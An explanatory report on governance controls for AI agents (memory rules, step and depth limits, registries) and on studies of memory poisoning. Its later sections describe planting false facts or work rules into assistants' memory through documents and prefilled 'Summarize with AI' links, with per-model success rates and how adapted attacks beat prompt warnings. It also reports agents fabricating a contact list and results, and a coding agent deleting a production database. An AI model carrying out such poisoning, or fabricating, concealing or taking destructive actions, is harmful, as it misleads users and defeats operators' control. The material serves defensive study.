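# Governance controls for AI agents: memory management, recursion limits and agent inventories

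## How agents remember, delegate and come to be registered

An AI agent is software in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers' questions. Many agents keep information from one session to the next, and some start further agents and hand them part of the work. Setting one up takes little technical skill, so an organisation can easily have agents running that nobody has recorded. Governance controls for agents are rules on what an agent's memory may hold and for how long, software caps on loops and delegation, and inventories of which agents exist and who is responsible for them.

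Insurers, for example, already hand claims to agents. Since July 2025, Allianz has used a system of agents in Australia to handle claims from customers whose food spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a planner agent starts the work, and other agents check the customer's coverage, confirm the weather event, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. A cyber agent oversees data security, an audit agent writes a summary, and a person makes the payment decision.

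Suppose an insurer runs an orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task among other agents. The orchestrator starts three other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. One checks coverage, one looks for fraud, and one works out the payout and prepares the payment. A claims officer approves each payment.

### The agent loop

Say a customer claims 250 dollars for the contents of a freezer. The orchestrator's language model receives the claim along with its instructions and outputs a plan and a first action, such as looking up the policy. The program around the model runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then outputs another action, and so on until it outputs a final answer or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the three steps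 plan, act and observe, and does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It uses "planning" only to mean output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

The model only produces output. The surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that output into actions by running tools, which are functions such as querying the policy database, sending a letter or creating a payment. The program can also hold an action until a person approves it. Whatever the payout sub-agent's model outputs, money leaves the account only if the program runs the payment tool. An enforced control operates at this point, in software outside the model. A control can also be written as an instruction in the model's prompt, which the model usually but not always follows.

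### Context window and persistent memory

At every step, the program sends the model the instructions, the claim and the results so far. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. When the session ends, the text it was sent is lost unless the program has saved some of it. Persistent memory is information an agent stores outside its current session and can read back in later ones. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the volatile state of an ongoing session and long-term memory that survives it.

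*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents still need separate memory even though context windows have grown a great deal. A longer window gives the model more room to work in, but it stores nothing across sessions and provides no means of deletion or access control. A company needs both of those controls to enforce a rule such as "delete customers' medical details after 30 days".

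Persistent memory takes several forms, and a system may use more than one.

Files are the simplest form of agent memory. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a developer can give a sub-agent a memory directory that persists across conversations. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code puts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's main file, whichever comes first, into the sub-agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it starts with. The sub-agent also gets tools to edit the directory. Its notes from earlier conversations therefore appear alongside its instructions, which is convenient but also allows a false note to do damage.

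Assistants often save facts about a user, such as a policyholder's preference for email, and insert them into later conversations. Larger collections go into searchable stores, such as a database or an index that finds text by similarity of meaning, and the program retrieves only the few items that seem relevant to the case. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) also counts a model's trained weights as memory, but an operator cannot inspect or delete individual entries in the weights, so rules on memory mostly concern external memory.

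Several agents can also share one memory store, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes as a way to pass experience between them. In the claims system, the fraud sub-agent might record that a repair firm's invoices are genuine, and the payout sub-agent might rely on that record a month later. Errors can spread the same way, as in a case Reid and colleagues recount from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, which o3 had asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Nobody had attacked the system. Reid and colleagues think that provenance, a record of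 where a stored item came from and who or what wrote it, would have helped distinguish the empty file from a real one, though they call none of the available measures a clean fix.

### How an agent starts another agent

The orchestrator's model starts a sub-agent with a tool call. The model outputs a description of the task, and the program starts a second loop with its own instructions and a fresh context window, then returns the sub-agent's final message as the tool's result. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, specifies that this task description is normally the only content a parent agent passes down, so the sub-agent does not see the parent's conversation. If the orchestrator leaves out that the coverage check is still pending, the payout sub-agent lacks that information. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend structured hand-overs using a form with fields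 for the claim number, policy number, date and amount, so that software can detect an empty field before anyone acts on it.

Sub-agents receive permissions separately. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can list the tools a sub-agent may use, but a sub-agent without a list inherits every tool available to sub-agents. In the claims system, the fraud checker, which only needs to read documents, might then be able to create payments. Sub-agents also inherit broader settings. If a user has turned off permission prompts in the main Claude Code conversation, its sub-agents run without them too, even if their own definitions specify something stricter. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, sub-agents in its coding agent Codex similarly inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what they may access on the computer. Reid and colleagues instead advise narrowing authority at each hand-over.

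A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from a person to an agent and on to further agents. In the example, it runs from the claims officer to the orchestrator to the payout sub-agent, and it grows if the payout sub-agent starts a helper. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four allied countries warn in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that such chains are "not always visible to operators". The helper may also keep running after someone has stopped the orchestrator, unless the shutdown signal passes down the chain.

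### Two different recursion limits

Developers use the phrase "recursion limit" for two things that have little to do with each other.

In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a recursion limit is a step limit, which caps how many times an agent's loop may run. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the help page for the error that appears when a run hits the cap, gives the example of two stages that hand over to each other for ever. A run can hit the cap even if no agent has started another.

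Elsewhere recursion refers to levels. OpenAI and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation of an open-source personal agent, both use "recursive delegation" to mean sub-agents starting their own sub-agents. The matching control is a depth limit, which caps the number of levels of sub-agents beneath the first agent. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), "recursion depth" also counts levels, but for a model that calls itself on pieces of a long text.

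Depth limits and step limits catch different failures. If the coverage sub-agent queries the policy database, gets an error and keeps retrying without end, the depth stays at one level, so a depth limit never stops it. If the orchestrator hands a claim to a sub-agent, which hands it to another, and so on, each agent takes only a step or two, so a step limit that counts each agent separately never stops the chain from growing.

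The two also multiply. Let each agent take at most $s$ steps, let each step start at most one sub-agent, and let the depth limit be $d$. The largest possible number of agents is then

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^d.$$

If each agent can take ten steps and start another agent at each step, a depth limit of one allows up to 11 agents and 110 steps in total. A depth limit of three allows up to 1,111 agents and 11,110 steps. Real systems will rarely reach these totals, but two limits that each look modest can still permit a very large bill, so some frameworks also cap spending or the number of agents running at once.

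### Identity, inventory and registry

An agent identity lets other systems tell which agent is acting and on whose behalf. In practice it is an identifier and a credential, such as a cryptographic key, that the agent presents when it connects to another system. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish running copies of the same agent and link each one to a named owner. If all four agents in the claims system log in through one service account, the payment log shows only that account, so nobody can tell from the log whether the payout sub-agent or the fraud checker created a wrong payment.

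An agent inventory is a list of the agents an organisation runs, with the owner, purpose and access of each. It can be as simple as a spreadsheet. A registry is an inventory tied to agent identities, so that systems can refuse agents that are not on it. For example, an employee might add a fourth sub-agent to the claims system to draft letters to customers. If the organisation has only an inventory, the new agent can run while missing from the list, which makes it an unregistered agent, or shadow agent. With a registry, the policy database finds no key for the agent and refuses the connection.

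Refusing unlisted agents works only at systems that check the registry. An agent that uses an employee's login looks like that employee. Official guidance therefore pairs refusing unlisted agents with regularly comparing the registry to the agents actually running.

Companies also differ in what they count. Allianz (2026) reports more than 900 AI use cases on its internal register and describes the seven-agent food-spoilage system as one use case. Even a complete register of use cases may not show how many agents exist or what each can access.

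### Three risks and four tests

The risks and their matching controls are these:

- False or hostile content can get into an agent's persistent memory and affect what the agent does later, which is known as memory poisoning. The control is a set of rules on what memory may store, who or what may write to it, and how long an item stays.
- A loop or a delegation chain can continue far past any useful point, spending money and spreading permissions as it goes. The control is a step limit together with a depth limit.
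- An unregistered agent can use company data and systems while nobody is responsible for it. The control is an inventory, or better a registry.

All of this is easy to write into a policy. Whether a control holds in a running system depends on four further things.

It has to act outside the model, as an example from Anthropic's documentation shows. Opus 5 starts sub-agents more readily than earlier models did, so in its standard configuration Claude Code adds a line to the prompt telling the model not to start any unless asked. Anthropic warns developers that such an instruction "only steers Claude" and tells them to set the numerical limits as well, because the program enforces those whatever the model decides. Similarly, a prompt in the claims system that forbids payments above 500 dollars only steers the model, so the payment tool itself has to reject them.

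A control has to cover every path. Claude Code normally allows 20 sub-agents to run at once and refuses to start more, but Anthropic lists several exceptions. A resumed sub-agent counts toward the 20, but the limit isn't checked when it resumes, so the count can go above 20. One high-effort mode is exempt, and agents started by certain other features have their own limits. There is also no cap on the total number of sub-agents in a session. A memory rule can have similar gaps. If an insurer filters what is saved to memory from customers' messages but not what sub-agents save from attached documents, unfiltered content can still enter memory through the attachments.

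A control against runaway loops has to be on by default. The teams most exposed to such loops are probably the ones that have never opened the settings page, so an opt-in control will tend to miss them. Anthropic's kit limits depth and the number of simultaneous sub-agents by default, but it has no spending limit until a developer sets one. Some older releases lack certain limits or have different defaults.

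Finally, someone has to be able to measure a control's failures. Reid and colleagues separate controls from the activities that check whether controls work. One of their suggestions is to slip known errors into the queue of actions awaiting human approval and count how many the reviewers catch. The insurer could do this with invented claims, and it could test its registry by counting the running agents missing from it. Measuring failures is harder when a control fails silently. For example, Claude Code ignores a setting whose name it does not recognise and reports no error, so a developer who misspells the name of the step-limit setting in a sub-agent's file gets a sub-agent with no step limit. To find out, the developer has to search the debug log, or give the sub-agent a task that needs more steps than the limit allows and see whether it stops.

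## What governments and standards bodies ask for

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance that touches on all three risks. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and never to give an agent unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice would keep the example insurer's agents away from customers' medical details, and probably away from payments. But the agencies also describe scenarios in which agents approve payments and handle refunds, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further.

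### The six agencies' guidance

The agencies are most specific about inventories. They want developers to give each agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. They also want the organisation to keep a trusted registry that links each identity to the roles it may perform, compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Blocking unlisted keys matters because if the insurer retires its fraud checker but leaves the key valid, anyone who finds the key can log in as the fraud checker.

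The text sets no interval for "periodically," so an annual comparison would satisfy it. Even with monthly comparisons, an unregistered agent could operate for up to a month on any system that doesn't check the registry.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges or "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". An expiry timer ends a sub-agent's authority at a set time, even if the sub-agent has not finished. A grant chain records who gave which permission to whom, so an investigator can trace a payment back to the person who authorised it.

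The wording is ambiguous, though. It could mean that every delegation needs approval, a timer and a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval as long as the timer and record exist. Under the second reading, the payout sub-agent could start helpers whenever its model output a request for one. Neither reading limits how many levels of helpers there can be, and the agencies give no figure for a depth limit. They also put this recommendation in a list about managing third-party components, where a team that builds its agents in-house might not look.

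A timer only helps if other systems check it when the agent acts. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation decisions saved at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies therefore want a central service to verify identity and authority at every request.

The guidance describes how loops cause failures better than it describes how to control them. In one scenario, a small flaw in orchestration makes agents replan and hand off vague subtasks repeatedly, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system and parts of it fail. Agents then invent results, and other agents accept them as true. To prevent this, the guidance recommends limiting resource use with controls such as rate limits, which are supposed to interrupt long-running tasks.

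A rate limit is poorly suited to stopping a runaway loop because it only caps how often an agent may act. An agent held to one tool call a second can still make 86,400 calls in a day. Stopping the loop takes a cap on total steps, time or spending, and the agencies suggest no figure for any of these. They separately ask developers to define explicit control flows that bound an agent's planning. A step limit would meet that request, but so would many other controls.

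Memory gets the least attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners rely mainly on monitoring. They say operators should monitor memory interactions, prompts and tool calls, and log what information the agent retrieved. Such a log could help the insurer work out which stored note led to a wrong payment, but it would not have kept the note out of memory. The agencies set no retention period. They also acknowledge that agent logs are often so large and repetitive that it is hard to find meaningful information in them, which weakens a control that consists mostly of logging.

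### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers much of the same ground in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published the first version in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA worries about "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It proposes a single system that issues every agent identity and tracks the permissions attached to each. This is slightly stricter than a registry that someone fills in afterwards, because an agent that bypasses the system gets no identity of its own. Each identity must link to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is weaker than the named owner that Reid and colleagues want, because someone then has to trace the supervising agent to a person.

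IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last only for a set time or session, and that the agent be unable to pass it on by default. A person also should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA admits that current identity systems do not work well when agents start several sub-agents in turn.

One of its case studies gives an example of time-bound authority at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent needs a new credential each month, so nobody has to remember to revoke the old one.

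IMDA, too, recommends rate limits to prevent excessive tool use. The closest thing to a step limit comes from another company, Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires. Two automated checks score each answer, and the agent revises it. The run ends if the answer hasn't passed both within three iterations.

The same project produced something close to a retention rule. Cyber Sierra's team found that the agent gave wrong answers when it used expired documents, or old questionnaires that had relied on them. The team labelled the source material with version and expiry dates so that only current documents reached the agent. These were company files rather than notes the agent had written, but the approach would also suit persistent memory. An old item can stay in storage for auditors while the program stops retrieving it. IMDA's own sample controls on memory are less detailed.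 IMDA advises limiting agents' access to shared memory and counts persistent memory as an extra risk when an agent handles sensitive data.

IMDA is clearest on where a control should operate: it prefers enforced controls to instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions.

### OWASP and NIST

OWASP is an open community of security specialists known for its lists of common software risks. In December 2025, it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). The list is organised by risk, with mitigations for each, so it corresponds only loosely to the government documents.

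Memory and context poisoning is one of the ten. OWASP (2025) gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example in its post introducing the list. Other entries cover insecure messages between agents and cascading failures, where a false signal spreads through automated systems and does increasing damage.

The list also includes "rogue agents", by which OWASP means agents that conceal things or act on goals nobody gave them. An agent can be rogue in this sense even if it is properly registered. OWASP's example is an incident at the software company Replit, whose coding agent, as Reid and colleagues recount, deleted a live production database.

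The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered the least guidance on agents so far. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, but it predates most of today's agents and has no rules on their memory, loops or delegation. NIST asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and announced an initiative on agent standards in February. These were steps towards a standard, but neither gave insurers anything to adopt. In May the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, two of them American, still complained of "the immaturity of relevant standards" and referred readers to NIST's general documents on AI risk and network security.

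| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA | OWASP | NIST's 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Monitor memory interactions; no retention period | Limit access to shared memory | Lists memory and context poisoning as a risk | Nothing specific to agents |
| Loops | Rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks | Rate limits on tool use | Lists cascading failures as a risk | Nothing specific to agents |
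| Delegation | Expiry timers and recorded grant chains; no depth limit | Time-bound authority that agents cannot pass on by default | Lists insecure messages between agents as a risk | Nothing specific to agents |
| Inventories | Trusted registry, compared periodically with live agents; refuse unlisted agents and keys | One central system issues and tracks all agent identities | Lists rogue agents, meaning misbehaving rather than unlisted ones | Inventory of AI systems |
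| Binding? | No | No | No | No |

Even the government documents are advisory. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance to organisations.

The documents agree on a lot, but they aren't independent of each other. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP for threat modelling, and IMDA cites both OWASP and an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work. Some of the same people are also involved. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on NIST's website, Sotiropoulos (2026) lists roles as co-lead of OWASP's Top 10, OWASP's representative in a US government AI safety consortium and author of a guide to the British government's AI security code. The agreement may simply mean that a fairly small group of specialists shares the same ideas.

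### Where one organisation's controls stop

Nearly all of these controls assume that an organisation can reach the agents it wants to control. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose whatever rules it likes.
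- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept a common set of rules, either by mutual agreement or as a condition of using somebody's platform.
- In open environments, agents meet with no central authority over them. Some may follow voluntary standards, but nobody can make the others do so.

An organization can misjudge its tier by counting only the agents it owns. The example insurer owns all four of its claims agents, which would be singular governance if no other agents were involved. But if a policyholder's personal AI assistant files the claim, the system includes an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues put Allianz's claims agents in the federated tier, among services that a customer's own agent might use after the customer accepts the terms. If the insurer can't rely on customers to keep to those terms, the environment is open.

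When agents from several organisations work together, the registry is the first control to fall short. The insurer can list its own agents, but it can't see how a repair firm has configured the agent that sends in invoices, or check the firm's logs. If a payment goes wrong, each company has only part of the record. To combine their records, they need a common identity system and a shared log that neither can secretly alter. Each company also signs the entries for its own agents. The signature commits the company to its account of an action, but doesn't prove that the action took place.

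Withdrawing an agent's authority also gets harder. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent allowed to spend 20,000 dollars. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller is another company, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A one-day expiry timer would have forced a new check before the deal closed.

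Retention rules have a similar problem. An insurer can delete a customer's medical details from its own agents' memory after 30 days, but not the copy that a repair firm's or hospital's agent has saved, so it has to restrict what it shares beforehand. One method is to let agents work only with placeholders, while separate software fills in the real values that each recipient is allowed to have.

Step limits work better, since each company can still stop its own agents, but it can't limit the load that other companies' agents put on a shared service. A company that restrains its agents may even be at a disadvantage, because it leaves more of the service for everybody else's. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. They conclude that the platform has to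 enforce quotas.

In an open environment without shared rules, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent. Commercial platforms can do it for agents they host, but people who run agents on their own computers have no such issuer. An insurer that refused all unlisted agents, for example, would turn away many legitimate customers along with the impostors. Counting identities doesn't help much either, because one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

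Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because no central service notifies everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues think works badly for agents that run for long periods. No single operator can stop a failure that is spreading through tools used by many organisations.

The insurer can still control its own agents. It can give them few tools, treat everything they receive as untrusted, and put hard limits on their actions and total resource use. It can also avoid the higher tiers where possible. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD does something similar by confining agents built into an outside vendor's software to that vendor's products by default.

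### What the law requires

Some inventories are compulsory, but the main legal duties in the European Union and the United States don't require a count of individual agents.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of most high-risk AI systems to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its high-risk duties start later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the example insurer, because the Act's high-risk list for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for spoiled food.

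The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to requiring an inventory of agents. It requires banks and insurers to keep inventories of their information and technology assets, including software, which arguably covers agents. But an insurer could list its claims system as one asset without mentioning that it contains four agents.

US federal agencies must compile annual inventories of AI use cases, with some exceptions. One use case can involve any number of agents, as in Allianz's internal register.

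Memory is a partial exception to the lack of binding rules, at least when it contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and their processing records must include planned deletion times where possible. An insurer in the EU therefore needs a defensible retention period for customer data in its agents' memory, even though the six agencies don't suggest one. Existing procedures may not cover that data. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that traditional data governance covers information as an organisation collects it, but not what a system later infers or remembers.

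Contracts can fill some of the gap. Companies in a federated system can make logging or joint testing a condition of taking part. Reid and colleagues also point to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires a full log of each chain of actions. The standard applies only to organisations that choose to adopt it or whose customers insist on it.

### Can anyone test compliance?

Critics could object that this kind of guidance gives organisations a long list of things to do but little help in finding out whether they worked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners largely concede this. They write that current methods for evaluating agent security can react to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture real deployments only partly, and that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Reid and colleagues add that in systems of several agents, the number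 of possible states grows very quickly with each extra agent and the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers need many repeated runs.

Testing a particular control is much easier than proving a whole system safe. In its advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, for example by making a sub-agent unavailable or corrupting an intermediate result, and measuring whether the system stops the fault from spreading.

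This works well for enforced controls. The insurer can start an unregistered agent and see whether the policy database blocks it, or let a grant expire and then try to make a payment. These tests clearly pass or fail, and they don't require predicting what a language model will do in general.

The agencies' guidance doesn't specify how tight a limit should be. A cap of a million tool calls a minute is still a rate limit, and an auditor with only the guidance would have no figure to compare it with. A single official number might be worse, though, because three attempts may be plenty for a questionnaire and far too few for an agent repairing a large program. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds is hard. But the agencies could ask each organisation to write down its own figure, give a reason for it, and test against it.

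The objection is strongest for memory monitoring. If the insurer's monitors raise no alarm for six months, the memory may contain no false entries, or the monitors may be missing them. The insurer could plant false notes in a test copy and count how many the monitors flag. The agencies don't suggest what share the monitors should catch.

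## False memories in deployed assistants and agents

A false note in an agent's memory does no harm on the day it arrives. Suppose a repair firm's invoice leads the insurer's payout sub-agent to save a note that a certain customer's claims no longer need photographs. The insurer loses money only if the note is still there when the customer claims again, the program includes it in the model's input, and the model follows it. That makes four stages:

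- Written: an agent, or a separate memory program, saves the false item.
- Kept: the item survives until a later session because nobody has deleted or corrected it and it has not expired.
- Retrieved: the program includes the item in the model's input during that session.
- Acted on: the model's output follows the item.

Let $p_w$, $p_k$, $p_r$ and $p_a$ be the rates at which false items get through these stages, each counting only the items that got through the stages before. The share of attempts that end in a wrong action is then

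$$p_w \times p_k \times p_r \times p_a.$$

A filter on what an agent may save lowers $p_w$, and a retention limit lowers $p_k$. If both fail, a payment tool that rejects claims without photographs still blocks the payment, whatever the model has read in its notes.

### Planting a fact through a document

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured three of these rates for six models that were current in May 2026. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false item can lie unused until a suitable task comes up. The attacker controls only some outside content that the user gives the assistant, such as a document or web page, cannot see or edit the user's memory, and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker plants text in that content to try to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user. The researchers used the same text throughout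 and changed only the fact.

The researchers paired 700 documents, including court cases, news articles, code and company filings, with invented facts. In 500 pairs, the fact concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for one brand of cola. The other 200 contained false rules for an agent's work, for example that the user wants a liability clause left out of finished job offer letters. An attempt counted as a success only if another language model judged that the saved item meant what the attacker intended.

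To measure the later effect, the researchers opened a new session without the document and placed the false item among the user's genuine memories. They tested false facts in conversations of three to six turns, and false work rules by having an agent do a task in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. Half the tasks were related to the false item. Because the researchers placed the item themselves, they could also test models that had seldom saved false items.

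| Model | Saved the false fact | Saved the false work rule | Followed the fact later | Followed the work rule later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

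The last two columns cover related tasks in which the model's input already contains the false item. Each figure in those columns comes from 100 tests, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of the false work rules, but it followed 60% of those already in its memory. Its protection comes mostly from not saving false rules. Agents in one company may well share a memory store, and if Sonnet 4.6 shared one with an agent that saves more false rules, it would lose much of that protection.

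The rates in the first two columns apply when the model itself decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a separate memory program that reads the conversation afterwards. It received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so a false fact had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. Fewer false items got through for every model, though the rate for DeepSeek V4-Pro was still above 80%. Of five models tested inside the memory program, the strictest let through 24% of the false items and the most permissive, which was used for the main results, let through 64%.

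At the later stages, relevance to the task made the biggest difference. When a separate model chose which memories to include, it picked the false item in at least 90% of related tasks. In unrelated tasks, it picked 3–8% of the false facts and 13–18% of the false work rules. Even when models were given the false item, they followed it in at most 17% of unrelated tasks. The researchers think a false item works best when it looks like ordinary background, such as a preference or an office rule, because the model can then follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

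Some products, ChatGPT among them according to the study, put every saved memory into the model's input. There, the retrieval stage stops nothing.

For five of the six models, the researchers also multiplied the stages together. Take false facts and related tasks for GPT-5.4. In the 100 cases used for this calculation, the model saved 94% of the false facts, the memory program retrieved 95.7% of those, and the model followed 45.6% of what it was given:

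$$0.940 \times 0.957 \times 0.456 \approx 0.41.$$

So about four in ten attempts succeeded from start to finish. Across the five models, the success rate ranged from 41% to 74% for false facts and from 3% to 66% for false work rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for false work rules because it saved only three of the 100, though it later followed all three. In unrelated tasks, no model's rate exceeded 5%.

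None of these figures includes the rate at which false items are kept. The false item was not deleted and did not expire between sessions, so the calculation treats $p_k$ as 1. The insurer therefore can't use it to judge whether a 30-day or one-day retention limit would have helped.

Agents followed the false rule in 27 of 30 tests on server administration but in only 5 of 54 on social media, counting related and unrelated tasks together. When models other than Claude didn't follow a false rule, they usually ignored it without comment. The user then gets no warning, and the rule stays in memory, so the agent may still follow it in a later task where it seems more relevant.

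### What the tests on live products add

The rates above come from laboratory copies of the products. Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt each company's instructions to its model, partly from leaked texts, and copied how each product presents documents and saves memories. Results depended heavily on this set-up. In a 100-case comparison, GPT-5.5 saved 97% of the false items in the set-up modelled on ChatGPT, 3% in the one modelled on Claude, and 1% in the one modelled on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in the Claude set-up and 77% in the ChatGPT one. An organisation therefore can't judge its risk from the model alone. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, likewise found that a single poisoned observation can affect later sessions, with large differences between memory systems.

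The researchers then tried 25 documents on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false item in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In some Gemini runs, the assistant reported saving a memory, but none appeared in the user's list.

The researchers chose attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, where most attempts to plant a work rule in Claude failed, so 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate against Claude. The live test does show that the laboratory copies were fairly accurate, at least for ChatGPT and Claude, and that real products will save an invented fact from a document. It tested only whether assistants save such facts. The evidence that they later act on them comes from the simulated sessions.

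### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that work through the text sent to the model, so none of them is an enforced control.

A short warning against saving information because a document asks for it cut the share of false facts Gemini saved from 88.6% to zero. With the same warning, GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6%. A longer warning, written and revised by an automated process, brought the rate down to 6.2% or less for every model. But when the researchers let the attack adapt to this warning, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

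They also put markers around the document to label it as untrusted. GPT-5.5 then saved under 5% of the false facts, but GPT-5.4 saved about 70%, and DeepSeek nearly 79%. Markers combined with the short warning worked better against the adapted attack, except on DeepSeek, which still saved more than half.

The warnings had little effect on normal use. In 840 tests where users directly asked the assistants to remember something, the models tried to save it in all but one. A company that already uses Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would benefit a good deal from adding a few lines of warning text, but the same lines may not work if it changes models.

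The study did not systematically test the measures that an organisation would be most likely to write into a memory policy: deletion, correction, review by users, and edits that take account of where an item came from.

### Promotional links

Companies have also tried to promote themselves by planting entries in assistants' memories, which Microsoft (2026) calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website or email includes a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, both to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of marketing copy.

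Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Free tools let a website owner add such a button by installing a plugin, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

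Microsoft emphasises that every case came from a real business and none from hackers or scammers. This pattern is partly due to the researchers' search for prompts with a promotional purpose. The figures don't measure how often criminals try the same thing.

The 50 prompts also provide little evidence of harm, because they are only attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the item, or how many recommendations changed. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report opens with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a fictitious cloud provider on a poisoned recommendation. The later examples, about a failed investment and an unsafe children's game, are also hypothetical.

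Still, the practice poses a problem for the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, which direct the model to distrust instructions inside a document and honour what the user types. A prefilled request appears in the box where the user types. An assistant that followed the optimised warning exactly would probably save the company's claim, because the request appears to come from the user. A provenance record could also list the user as the source, unless the program recorded that the text had come from a link.

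Microsoft provides security teams with searches for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Customers of one of its paid products can also find out who clicked the links. The searches can't show whether anything was saved to an assistant's memory. Someone has to check the list of saved memories, which most assistants provide in their settings, and delete whatever looks wrong. Microsoft doubts that affected users would know how to do this.

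### A mailing list that never existed

The invented contact list in the AI Village, mentioned earlier, arose without an attacker. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, says in its *Season 2 Recap* that the agents had chosen to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They ran for two hours a day, each with its own computer and memory, and visitors could write in their group chat.

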